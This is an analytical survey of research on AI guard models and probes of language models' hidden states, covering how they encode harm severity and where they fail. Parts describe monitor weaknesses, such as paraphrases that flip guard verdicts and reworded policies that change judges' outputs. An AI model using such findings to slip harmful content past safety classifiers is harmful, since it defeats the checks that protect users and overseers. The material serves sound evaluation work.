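General text encoders retain some of the difference between safe and dangerous advice, but this difference has little effect on the distances between embeddings. Training on safety labels should make it more prominent. What else a model retains depends on its training task.

### What each training task rewards

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the company Reflection released for reviewing logged conversations. The developers started from their own 32-layer language model and fitted a probe for safety violations to each layer. The probes did best in the middle layers, as probes also did in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) and *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), so the developers kept only the first 18 layers. They added two linear readouts, one for requests and one for responses.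 Each takes the hidden state at the last token of the message and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 categories of harm. The developers then trained the whole network on 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models and on a larger model's scores for another 106,978.

For a label y (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and a score p, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

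Publishing millions of stolen health records and passing on a friend's phone number are both violations, so both are labeled y = 1. A guard that scores both at 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on each. If it scored the phone number at 0.6 because that violation is less serious, its loss on that item would be 0.51. Training therefore discourages scores that reflect severity, although the hidden states may still encode severity. Scores may also rise with severity by accident, because grave violations are often the clearest.

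The guard does have to retain information about the kind of harm. Many records involve several kinds, and the labels may omit some of them. The developers therefore left unlabelled categories out of the loss for harmful records, except for at most one unrelated category per record, which they trained towards 0. This teaches the guard to separate fraud from self-harm, for example, without teaching it to separate fraud from other illegal activities. In tests, the highest of the 14 scores caught 1,162 harmful requests, and the score for the labelled category alone caught 1,114 of them at the same cut-off. The largest gaps were in sexual content and illegal activities, which overlap with sex crimes and fraud respectively.

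A guard has to retain more information to predict labels with more levels. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines four levels of severity for each of 11 topics. For privacy, level 1 is a general discussion, level 2 is general instructions, level 3 is detailed instructions and level 4 is actionable instructions. To predict these levels well, a guard has to represent severity within each topic.

Safety contrasts can also be used to test or tune a sentence encoder, an approach that dates back to *Safe-Embed* (2024). Tuning on pairs of similar texts with opposite safety labels pushes their embeddings apart, so the distances between embeddings reflect safety more strongly. But if the pairs contrast only safe with unsafe texts, the encoder may lose information about the severity and kind of harm.

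SafetyAnalyst, a 2025 system that shares some researchers with *PLURIHARMS*, uses an intermediate representation that people can read. An 8-billion-parameter language model lists the harmful actions a request could lead to, their effects and the people affected, along with possible benefits. A second step weighs these entries to produce a harmfulness score. The lists record the kinds of harm explicitly, but anything they omit can't affect the score. How the harms rank depends on the weights, which users can adjust.

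### Choosing the safer of two replies

Du, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, trained a small scorer to pick the safest of several replies from a chat model. They kept the chat model frozen and took one hidden state for the instruction and one for each reply, from roughly the lowest quarter of its layers. A single transformer layer then updates these vectors, so that each depends on all the others. A reply's score s is the cosine similarity between its updated vector and the instruction's. For one safe and one harmful reply, the loss is

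loss = log(1 + e^(−(s_safe − s_harmful)/τ))

where the constant τ sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable. The scorer only has to retain what separates the replies to one prompt, and it can ignore how harmful the worse reply is.

The scorer picked the safe reply in 80 to 96 percent of pairs across three chat models and three datasets. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it was right in 66 to 93 percent of pairs. A pretrained GPT-2 used as a reward model was right in 35 to 70 percent, but it is a weak comparison because it sometimes did worse than guessing.

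The choice of replies makes the high scores hard to interpret. Du and colleagues kept safe replies that contained words such as "Sorry" or "unable" and harmful replies that contained "sure" or "certainly". A program that searched for those words could sort most of the pairs. The scorer may have learned to recognise refusals, a problem that also affected the plots of Hajra and colleagues. Testing it on pairs where both replies answer the question, such as the warning about bleach and the go-ahead, would show whether it learned more than how to spot a refusal.

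### Predicting how harmful people find a request

Li and colleagues tested guard models on 50 held-out prompts from the 150 in *PLURIHARMS*, measuring how far each model's predictions were from each person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models gave one answer per prompt for everyone, while others predicted each person's ratings from that person's ratings of the other 100 prompts. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) later added newer models to the comparison in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. The table shows mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

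| Model | One answer for everyone | Fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, label | 0.403 | – |
| Random guessing | 0.386 | – |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.364 | – |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to ratings | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 | – |
| GPT-4.1, with rated examples | 0.254 | 0.196 |
| Kimi-K3 with reasoning, with rated examples | 0.235 | 0.168 |
| GPT-5.4, with rated examples | 0.228 | 0.176 |
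| SubJudge | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Lowest possible | 0.206 | 0 |

WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, outputs "yes" or "no" to classify whether a prompt is harmful. The estimated probability of harm is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Both WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst did far worse than GPT-4.1, a general model that was given no safety examples.

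Newer general models do better than GPT-4.1. Because raters disagree, no single answer to a prompt can match them all, and Shi and colleagues put the lowest possible error with one answer per prompt at 0.206. GPT-4.1's error without examples was 0.057 above that minimum, and GPT-5.4's error with examples was 0.022 above it. The newer comparison includes no recent guard models, so we can't tell from WildGuard's results how well current guard models would do.

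Fitting to individuals reduced the error for every model that Li and colleagues tested with and without it. A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot have an error below 0.206, so the best models must have learned something about each person, even if only how that person uses the scale.

### A large error doesn't mean that severity is missing

These results don't establish that guard models fail to represent severity, because absolute error can be high even when a model orders requests correctly. Suppose people rate the severity of three requests as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a guard gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The guard orders the requests as people do, but its average error is 0.35. A program that answers 0.6 every time has an average error of only 0.13, though it doesn't order the requests at all. WildGuard's developers trained it to decide whether a prompt is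 harmful, so its probability measures confidence in a label and wasn't meant to measure severity.

The error from random guessing can be used to estimate how well a constant answer would do on the real data. If the guesses were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average error for a rating y is y² − y + ½. An overall error of 0.386 then means that the ratings' average squared distance from 0.5 is 0.136. Their average absolute distance from 0.5 is therefore at most the square root of 0.136, or 0.37, and at least 0.136/0.5, or 0.27, because no rating is more than 0.5 from the middle. This distance is the error that always answering 0.5 would give. The errors of WildGuard's probabilities and SafetyAnalyst both fall within this range, so they don't show on their own that either system can rank the prompts. GPT-4.1's error is just below the range.

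SafetyAnalyst's weakness is harder to excuse than WildGuard's, because Li and colleagues fitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to the human ratings. Its lists still seem to contain information about severity, since harmful actions and effects it had listed were among the prompt features that explained part of the variance in ratings. The weakness may therefore lie in how the system combines its entries.

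Li and colleagues also predicted ratings from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a general chat model. They averaged its last-layer states over each prompt and compressed the result to 42 or 70 numbers. A linear model explained 33.9 percent of the variance in the ratings with 42 numbers and 39.1 percent with 70. But they appear to have fitted and scored the model on the same 150 prompts. Fitted that way without a penalty, even 42 random numbers per prompt would explain about 42/149, or 28 percent, of the variance. The researchers used a penalty, which limits this problem, but only a test on new prompts would show how much of the result is real.

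SubJudge is evidence that the readout matters a lot. Shi and colleagues built it from Qwen3.5-9B, which they had answer with a digit from 0 to 9. The score is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities, so a 50% probability each for 6 and 7 gives 6.5. With this readout, the original model had an error of 0.296 when it gave one answer for everyone. Training it to produce suitable digits lowered the error to 0.234. Further training on which of two ratings should be higher lowered it only to 0.228, well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement in the shared judgement therefore came from training the model to put its answers on the scale. The original model may already have ordered the requests fairly well, but absolute error doesn't measure ordering.

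### Do guard scores rise with severity?

Rank correlations avoid the problem with scale. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare guards' probabilities with graded human labels for culturally sensitive material from Southeast Asia. The paper's own guard agreed best with people and separated three levels of severity most clearly, though every guard had difficulty with the middle level. The scores of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overlapped substantially between levels, and these guards tended to score the most severe material too low.

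SEA-Guard's three-level training labels may explain its advantage. A language model graded each training item ten times on a five-step scale, and the researchers converted the average into "safe", "sensitive" or "harmful". But SEA-Guard also trained on material from Southeast Asia, so its advantage could come from local knowledge instead. Training two guards on the same texts, one with two labels and one with three, would test whether the extra label helps.

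Scores from OpenAI's widely used commercial moderation service also roughly follow severity, at least for suicide risk. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared these scores with four clinical levels of suicide risk, from indirect indicators to an attempt. The general self-harm score rose with severity and separated the levels best. The score for stated intent followed the same trend with more noise. The score for self-harm instructions, which targets a different kind of content, hardly distinguished the levels. Scores for suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour overlapped too much for any fixed cut-off to separate them cleanly.

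An earlier method, *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much safer one answer was than another directly from hidden states. It computed the average difference between an older language model's hidden states for harmless and harmful answers, projected new pairs of answers onto this direction, and sorted the results into ten grades. Reward models trained with these grades chose the harmless answer about 2 percent more accurately. However, the harmless answers that defined the direction were template refusals, so a high grade may mean only that one answer looks more like a refusal. The improvement also doesn't show that the grades match people's judgements of severity.

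None of these studies fitted a probe for severity to the internal layers of a guard model, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could fit the probe to human severity ratings of some prompts, then measure the rank correlation between its predictions and human ratings of new prompts. If the probe did well where the guard's own score did badly, training would have removed severity from the output but not from the representation.

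### Verdicts that leave little in between

Guards that reason before answering can be accurate and still give scores that are almost useless for ranking. Ovalle and colleagues tested several such models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. They first measured the F1 of each model's ordinary verdicts, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. On requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with Reflection's policy in its prompt, scored 88.5 percent, and Iris scored 88.8 percent.

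They then set each model's cut-off so that it flagged at most 5 percent of safe items. Iris still caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests, but DeepSeek caught only 46.6 percent. At a limit of 10 percent, DeepSeek caught 87.3 percent. This large jump means that many harmful requests scored almost the same as some safe ones. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models' verdict probabilities cluster near 0 or 1. Such a model has usually reached its verdict in its written reasoning before stating it, so the probability may no longer reflect how borderline the case was.

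The effect of more reasoning varied by model. Qwen3.8-27B caught 57.2 percent of harmful responses at the 5 percent limit with low reasoning effort but only 39.5 percent with high effort, while GLM-5.3-Flash did better with high effort. The probability of the final verdict is therefore not a reliable measure of severity in these models.

The test requests come in four levels: clearly harmless, borderline but harmless, borderline but harmful, and clearly harmful. Ovalle and colleagues merged these into two for scoring. Comparing the scores across all four levels would also show whether Iris preserves their order, beyond the two-way label. This check would be only partial, because the levels partly reflect how clear a case is rather than how grave.

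### The same meaning in other words

A representation of safety should give similar scores to texts that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six open guard models, all now superseded. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

For the main test, a small language model paraphrased responses and then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. At least one paraphrase reversed the label for 0.06 to 0.8 percent of the responses that a guard had confidently called safe, and for 36 to 75 percent of those it had confidently called unsafe. Many of the percentages behind the second range are simple fractions, such as 50, 60 and 75, which suggests that there were very few responses in the unsafe group. Some paraphrases may also have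 changed the meaning, because the same model wrote and checked them.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Consistency alone is not enough, because a guard that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. Training towards the paraphrases' average score reduced reversals but also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, because the scores drifted towards "safe". Pinneri and Louizos therefore used a lower target whenever a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest. This reduced the average reversal rate by 45 to 81 percent, and five of the six guards became more accurate on BeaverTails.

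The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. After training, Llama Guard's 8-billion-parameter version reversed fewer of its confident "unsafe" labels (down from 58 to 37 percent) but more of its confident "safe" labels (up from 6.5 to 10.0 percent). For the larger Granite Guardian, reversals of confident "safe" labels rose from 18.9 to 26.9 percent. The guards had therefore learned to ignore some changes of wording but were still sensitive to style.

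When a guard takes its policy from the prompt, its verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the grading rules for four general models without changing their meaning, and compared the results with those from repeating the same question unchanged. Rewording raised the odds of a changed verdict by a factor of 2.4 for GPT-5.4-mini and 16 for a Gemini Flash model. The increase was smallest for GPT-5.4-mini, partly because its verdicts often changed even when the question was identical.

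### Whose rules the classifier has learned

A high benchmark score shows only that a classifier applies rules similar to those behind the labels. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models judge ten public benchmarks under Reflection's policy. Both models rejected the original label for 675 of 3,021 BeaverTails answers. Of those, 613 had been labelled unsafe, which is 35 percent of all the answers with that label. Removing disputed items from another benchmark, Aegis 2.0, raised Iris's F1 on requests from 80 to 95 percent. Some of that increase was to be expected, because items whose labels strong models reject are also likely to be hard for other classifiers.

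The evidence that Iris matches human judgment is indirect. The language models that labelled its training data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. A different jury of language models labelled the test responses, so Iris's F1 of 89 percent on them measures agreement with other models, which may share mistakes that people wouldn't make.

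People who share local knowledge may agree on harms that a general classifier misses. For example, the guards that Tasawong and colleagues tried did not block a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim. They also tested commercial services on culturally sensitive requests in English, using a ranking measure on which 100 is perfect. On requests that people might type in ordinary use, OpenAI's moderation service scored 95.3, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety 88.5 and Google's Model Armor 86.6. On requests to generate cultural content, these services scored 45.5, 37.6 and 40.1 respectively, while the best version of SEA-Guard scored 61.2.

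The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing on this measure scores the same as the share of harmful items, which can differ between sets. SEA-Guard also had an advantage, since its lead author had helped create the benchmark and its training data covered the same kind of material. But the commercial services scored 16 to 24 points lower than SEA-Guard on identical requests, so their scores on ordinary safety material are a poor guide to whether they carry distinctions that depend on local knowledge.

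## Probing studies of chat models' hidden states

A guard model's benchmark score depends on its verdicts, but hidden states can contain distinctions that the verdicts don't reflect. Probes are the main tool for finding these distinctions. Researchers mostly fit them to open chat models, whose hidden states anyone can record.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher runs labelled texts through a frozen model and chooses which hidden states to use. The last token's state is a common choice because it can depend on the entire text, and the average of all the tokens' states is the usual alternative.

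*Agent Safety From Within*, a study of AI agents that use software tools, followed a typical procedure. The researchers rescaled each number in the hidden states to a common spread and fitted a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it estimates the probability that a record is unsafe as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Fitting adjusts the direction w and the constant b to reduce the same loss that guard models use, plus a penalty that grows with the length of w. The researchers chose the layer, the way of combining tokens and the size of the penalty on validation data, then scored the probe once on test data. The probe did best at layer 22 of 36 and slightly worse at the last layer.

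The penalty, known as regularisation, matters because hidden states have many dimensions and labelled examples are often few. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted each probe's 2,049 adjustable numbers to 64 sentences. A linear probe of that size can almost always reproduce any labelling of 64 sentences, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training sentences is not evidence that the hidden states encode the labelled distinction.

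A penalty that is too weak can also make a probe fragile. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. They fitted probes using prompts that told the models to reply "Yes" or "No", then tested the probes on new questions with that instruction and with two others. The table shows the AUC.

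| Penalty | "Yes" means correct | "A" means correct | "B" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weak | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

A researcher who tested only the original instruction would have picked the moderate penalty, and the probe would have done worse when the instruction changed. With a very strong penalty, w points almost exactly from the average of one class to the average of the other. Jang and colleagues used that difference of averages for their main results.

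All answers to one question, and all wordings of one prompt, should go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data, or the probe can succeed by recognising the question. Small test sets are misleading when a researcher reports the best layer. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's six main probes reached 100 percent accuracy at its best layer, but the test sets had at most 16 sentences, and a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 percent.

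Linear probes are the default partly because a more powerful probe might compute the distinction itself instead of finding it in the model. Lee and Kondor give another reason. Models with identical outputs can use different coordinates, so they argue that a family of probes should be able to produce the same scores after any linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift. They proved that the only families that can do this with a limited number of parameters are the polynomials up to some degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. A probe restricted to a few chosen units fails the requirement, since an idea carried by one unit in one model may be spread over hundreds in another. But on a task that required comparing tokens, a quadratic probe raised the AUC by 17 to 20 points over a linear one.

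A high score on new data shows only that a probe can decode the difference between the two sets of texts. Fitting a probe changes nothing in the model, so it can't show that the model uses that difference. The probe can also use any feature that predicts the labels, whether that is harm, the subject of the text or a refusal the model is about to give.

### Clusters of safe and unsafe prompts

Some researchers measure how far apart safe and unsafe inputs lie, without fitting a classifier. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, built a score of this kind, the Alignment Quality Index (AQI). They combine a model's layers into one vector per input, using layer weights that they train to push safe and unsafe inputs apart. They then calculate two standard measures of cluster quality. For two groups with n vectors in total, the Xie-Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski-Harabasz index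 (CHI) are

XBI = W / (n · d²)

CHI = (n − 2) · B / W

AQI = ½ · (1 / XBI) + ½ · CHI

W is the sum of squared distances from each vector to its group's average, and d is the distance between the two group averages. B is the sum, over all vectors, of the squared distance from the vector's group average to the overall average. A high AQI means the groups are compact and far apart.

Here is an invented example with four texts, encoded as (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 2). The first number depends on the subject and the second on whether the advice is dangerous. The same four vectors give very different scores depending on how we group them:

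| Grouping | W | B | d² | XBI | CHI | AQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.0625 | 8 | 12 |
| By advice | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A probe could separate the dangerous advice perfectly by reading the second number, but the AQI for that grouping is only a sixteenth of the AQI for subject, so the index measures how prominent a grouping is.

Borah and colleagues combine the two measures because they expect XBI to capture compactness and CHI to capture overall separation. But when the two groups are the same size, B equals n · d²/4, so CHI equals (n − 2)/(4 · XBI). Their dataset is half safe and half unsafe, so both measures rank representations in the same order and CHI adds no information to XBI.

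The tests used versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat 7B, with all scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The AQI was 0.85 and 0.78 for two versions trained on human preferences and 0.65 for one trained without safety data. It fell to 0.40 when the first version faced adversarial prompts. GPT-4's grades for the models' replies followed the same order, from 0.82 down to 0.42. Four conditions of one model are too few to establish that the index tracks safe behaviour in general.

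The AQI and the grades sometimes diverged, and Borah and colleagues interpret these cases as hidden failures. After further training on ordinary conversations, GPT-4's grade barely moved (0.83 to 0.82) while the AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. This drop could be an early warning, or it could be harmless, since Lee and Kondor's result implies that distances between final hidden states can change while a model's outputs stay the same. In another test, sampling GPT-4's words more randomly cut its grade from 0.82 to 0.42 but left the AQI above 0.8. Borah and colleagues count this stability as a strength, but users receive the sampled replies, which had become worse.

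The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. The safe prompts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and include requests to name Suriname's official language and define latent heat. The unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests and hate speech, and include requests for racist jokes and help with money laundering. The two groups differ in subject, source and style as well as safety, so a model that represented only the subject could produce two clean clusters. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic or vocabulary could create misleading clusters. The index would be more informative if they calculated it on safe and unsafe requests about the same subjects.

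### The same judgement under a different instruction

A probe can also respond to the word a model is about to output. Suppose we ask a model whether a reply is safe, and its hidden state has two numbers, one for its judgement and one for the coming "Yes" or "No". Safe replies give (1, 1) and unsafe ones (−1, −1), so a probe built from the difference between their averages has the direction (1, 1) after rescaling. If we then ask whether the reply is *unsafe*, the judgements stay the same but the answers swap, so safe replies give (1, −1) and unsafe ones (−1, 1). Both score 0 on the probe, and the AUC drops from 1 to 0.5.

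Jang and colleagues found a way to repair such a probe. They give a model the same input under two instructions and subtract one hidden state from the other. The input cancels, which leaves mostly the effect of the instruction. In the toy example the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the instruction acts only on the second number. In real models they collect the directions that recur in many such differences, typically about eight, as the columns of a matrix E. They then remove those directions from the probe:

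isolated direction = (I − EEᵀ) w

In the toy example, this turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which separates safe from unsafe replies under both questions. Finding E requires no safety or correctness labels, but fitting w still requires them.

The safety test used four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and answers from BeaverTails that humans had labeled, half safe and half unsafe. The effect of negation had been found from questions about correctness, so the method had not used the negated safety question before. The table shows the average AUC.

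| Instruction | Model's own verdict | Original probe | Isolated probe | Probe refitted to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means safe | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| "False" means safe | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.890 | 0.884 |
| "No" means safe | 0.793 | 0.522 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| "Is the response unsafe?" | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The isolated probe did about as well as one refitted with labels under each new instruction. On the correctness tasks, removing random directions or the directions that best identify the instruction did not improve the probe, so the improvement doesn't come from deleting an arbitrary part of the hidden state. Reading an earlier layer avoided most of the problem. Halfway through the network, the AUC for correctness was 0.78 under the ordinary, reversed and negated instructions. Near the end, it was 0.81 under the ordinary instruction but 0.63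 under negation.

This is good evidence that these models' hidden states keep a stable safety judgement when their verdicts become unreliable, but weaker evidence about what that judgement is based on. The researchers varied the instructions but did not pair safe and unsafe answers to the same question, so the isolated probe may still get part of its accuracy from the topic. Its 0.89 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.63 to 0.70 that Kadadekar's linear classifiers reached on matched BeaverTails answers. The probe also adds little when the question is clear, since the models' ordinary verdicts scored 0.894. Label errors in BeaverTails may limit even a perfect classifier to an AUC of about 0.90, which would leave little room to show an advantage on this dataset.

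### Agents whose words look harmless

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. For example, paying an invoice is safe if the user asked for the payment, but unsafe if the user only wanted the invoice checked. *Agent Safety From Within* calls the second case unsafe tool use and tests whether hidden states distinguish it from safe tool use.

The researchers took 180 pairs of agent records that have identical messages and actions and differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent passes a user's Twitter login to a tool. The safe version of the tool labels its two fields as a username and a password. The unsafe version labels them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so its description doesn't show which value is secret.

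The output scores of three guard models ranked the unsafe record above the safe one in at most about half of the pairs, no better than guessing. A direction fitted to the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94 percent of new pairs correctly, and in general chat models the figure was up to 98 percent. To check whether the direction only detected a badly described tool somewhere in the record, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the direction then ranked the edited record higher only 54 percent of the time.

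This control is unusually good, but the labels are less convincing. The benchmark's designers decided that a vague description makes the call unsafe, and the researchers didn't run the tools to see whether anything went wrong. Many people might judge the two Twitter records equally safe or equally careless. The experiment therefore shows that models encode whether the tool they call has a clear description, which may not be a safety distinction that people share. A guard trained on harmful content can also hardly be expected to detect this difference.

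A second set of 258 pairs tested harmful content while holding the scenario fixed. On this set, the guards' own scores were right more than 70 percent of the time. In the published example, one agent refuses to explain how to turn a drone into a weapon and the other complies, so these scores may partly reflect whether the agent refused.

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly at right angles. Directions fitted to separate halves of the same kind of pair had cosines of 0.81 to 0.87, so noise does not explain the result. But the two kinds of pair came from different benchmarks, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within one benchmark, after removing the direction that separates all unsafe records from safe ones. Each readout had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own kind of risk and only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

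Those low scores don't show how much the two kinds of risk have in common. Suppose that unsafe tool use differs from safe records by (3, 1) on average and harmful content by (3, −1), with equally many records of each. The two directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.8. Removing their shared part, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Each readout would then rank the other kind of risk below the safe records. Removing a difference of averages always has this effect, so the control confirms only that hidden states distinguish the two kinds of risk.

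The researchers also tested the probes on six benchmarks with 9,487 records in total. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, in percent. The guard model, AgentDoG, is specialised for agents, and the researchers used it as released.

| System | Other records from the training benchmarks | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 62.3 | 61.1 |
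| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Readout from many layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Readout from many layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

On benchmarks included in training, the frozen hidden states contained most of what training could extract, since retraining all of Qwen3-4B on the same records gave 84.2. On benchmarks left out of training, most of the probes' lead disappeared. The linear probe on Qwen3-4B fell from 77.5 to 41.7 on one of them, which is worse than chance. Each benchmark defines "unsafe" by its own policy, so a probe trained on all six can learn six sets of rules along with the style of each source. Scores on the left-out benchmarks therefore better estimate how much of a common safety distinction the probes detect.

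### One moral direction or several

A model might have one direction for wrongness, or it might have a separate one for each kind of wrong, since people object to cruelty, cheating and betrayal for different reasons. Reblitz-Richardson examined this with the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of where moral judgements come from. The categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models came from the research institute Ai2 and were base models, meaning they had not been trained as chat assistants.

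For each category, Claude wrote 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a sentence with moral content to a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each category to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones, then compared the six probes' directions. The cosines between them would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the categories as unrelated.

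The average cosine was about 0.26, so the directions are mostly distinct but share something. Six non-moral probes built in the same way, for properties such as tense, sentiment and register (how formal a text is), had an average cosine of only 0.013. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral properties with one common set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because every probe had learned the features of those sentences. A study that compares several kinds of harm with one pool of harmless prompts could accidentally create a "general harm direction" in the same way.

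The shared part may still not be specifically moral, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences as the missing control. The non-moral probes don't settle this, because their low cosines show only that sentiment and register are unrelated to each other, not whether either is related to the moral directions.

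Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the directions form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together, so directions should be more alike within each trio than between trios. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this. Care and sanctity, which belong to different trios, clustered together most consistently, at 10 of 16 layers.

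However, the test could not have confirmed the prediction. It ranks the predicted split among the ten possible ways of dividing six categories into two groups of three, so even a first-place rank would give a p-value of 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth, which doesn't support the theory but doesn't refute it either. With eight categories in two groups of four, there would be 35 possible splits, and the p-value could be as low as 0.03.

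These directions capture little of how models represent conflicts between moral categories. Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes to dilemmas that set two categories against each other, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the two categories' directions accounted for about 12 percent of the squared length of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated categories. A monitor built from one probe per moral category could therefore miss much of what a model represents when categories conflict.

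### Is there a distinct safety subspace?

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining some chosen directions. If a model represented safety in a separate subspace, developers could monitor or protect that subspace without affecting anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) that no such subspace exists.

In one experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compare hidden states for three sets of 5,000 prompts: mathematics problems, harmful questions from BeaverTails, and hateful statements from ToxiGen. For each set, they found the main directions, the fewest that account for a chosen share of the hidden states' total squared length. They measured how much the subspaces spanned by these directions overlap, from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 when one contains the other. The subspaces for the two harmful sets didn't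 consistently overlap more with each other than with the one for mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that models process safe and harmful prompts through shared representations and that safety isn't linearly separable.

The first conclusion fits the data, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose that safe replies have the form (x, y, 1) and unsafe ones (x, y, −1), where x and y vary widely with the subject. The main directions are the same for both sets. Even if we include the third number, the overlap is still 1, because a subspace that contains a vector also contains its opposite. Yet a readout of the third number separates the sets perfectly. The overlap test measures whether safe and harmful inputs vary along different directions, while a probe checks whether a boundary separates them. A probe could probably separate mathematics problems from hateful statements easily, but we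 would learn little about safety from that.

Ponkshe and colleagues have more direct evidence about a model's weights. They found the main directions of the weight change that turns a base model into a safe chat model. Then they trained the chat model further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the part they kept should preserve much of the new harmfulness but little of the new skill at mathematics.

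Keeping half of the possible directions in Llama-3.2-1B, chosen as the main directions of safety training, preserved 56 percent of the rise in harmfulness and 52 percent of the rise in mathematics accuracy, compared with about 40 to 45 percent for random directions. The results for the larger Llama-2 7B are less clear-cut. It retained 52 percent of the rise in harmfulness, against 21 to 25 percent for random directions, and 60 percent of the rise in mathematics accuracy, against 50 percent. The main directions of safety training therefore favoured harmfulness somewhat in that model, though far from exclusively. This is good evidence against defences that filter weight changes by subspace, but it has little bearing on whether a probe can read safety from hidden states.

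A model's representation of safety may also be mixed with its representation of language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied three chat models in eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. In each language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified the language, then measured how closely the directions of the two sets matched.

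The average cosine in the late layers was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, where random directions would give about 0.02. The match was weak in Gemma-2-9B's late layers. Because of the overlap, Llama and Qwen produced noticeably less Hindi when the researchers switched off features linked to harmful replies in Hindi, while Gemma's language hardly changed. Safety features also differed between languages, and in the late layers of all three models, those for English had the least in common with the rest.

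These features may not represent harm as people judge it. Language models labelled the data by deciding whether each chat model's own reply was harmful, so the features may instead predict whether the model will comply. Five features per language are also a small sample of everything related to safety. Some separation seems possible even in a model where safety and language features are strongly mixed. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose safety features at right angles to the language features, the output stayed in Vietnamese, but the reduction in harmful replies shrank from 20 to 12 percent. They also cite earlier work in which a refusal direction found in English worked in other languages. One direction could transfer well enough to be useful even if the strongest features differ between languages.

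A probe can succeed despite this kind of mixing, because it needs only one boundary that works for the texts it is used on, and variation along that boundary doesn't affect its scores. But if safety and language share directions, a probe fitted in one language may give shifted scores in another, so a cut-off chosen for English could block too much or too little in other languages.

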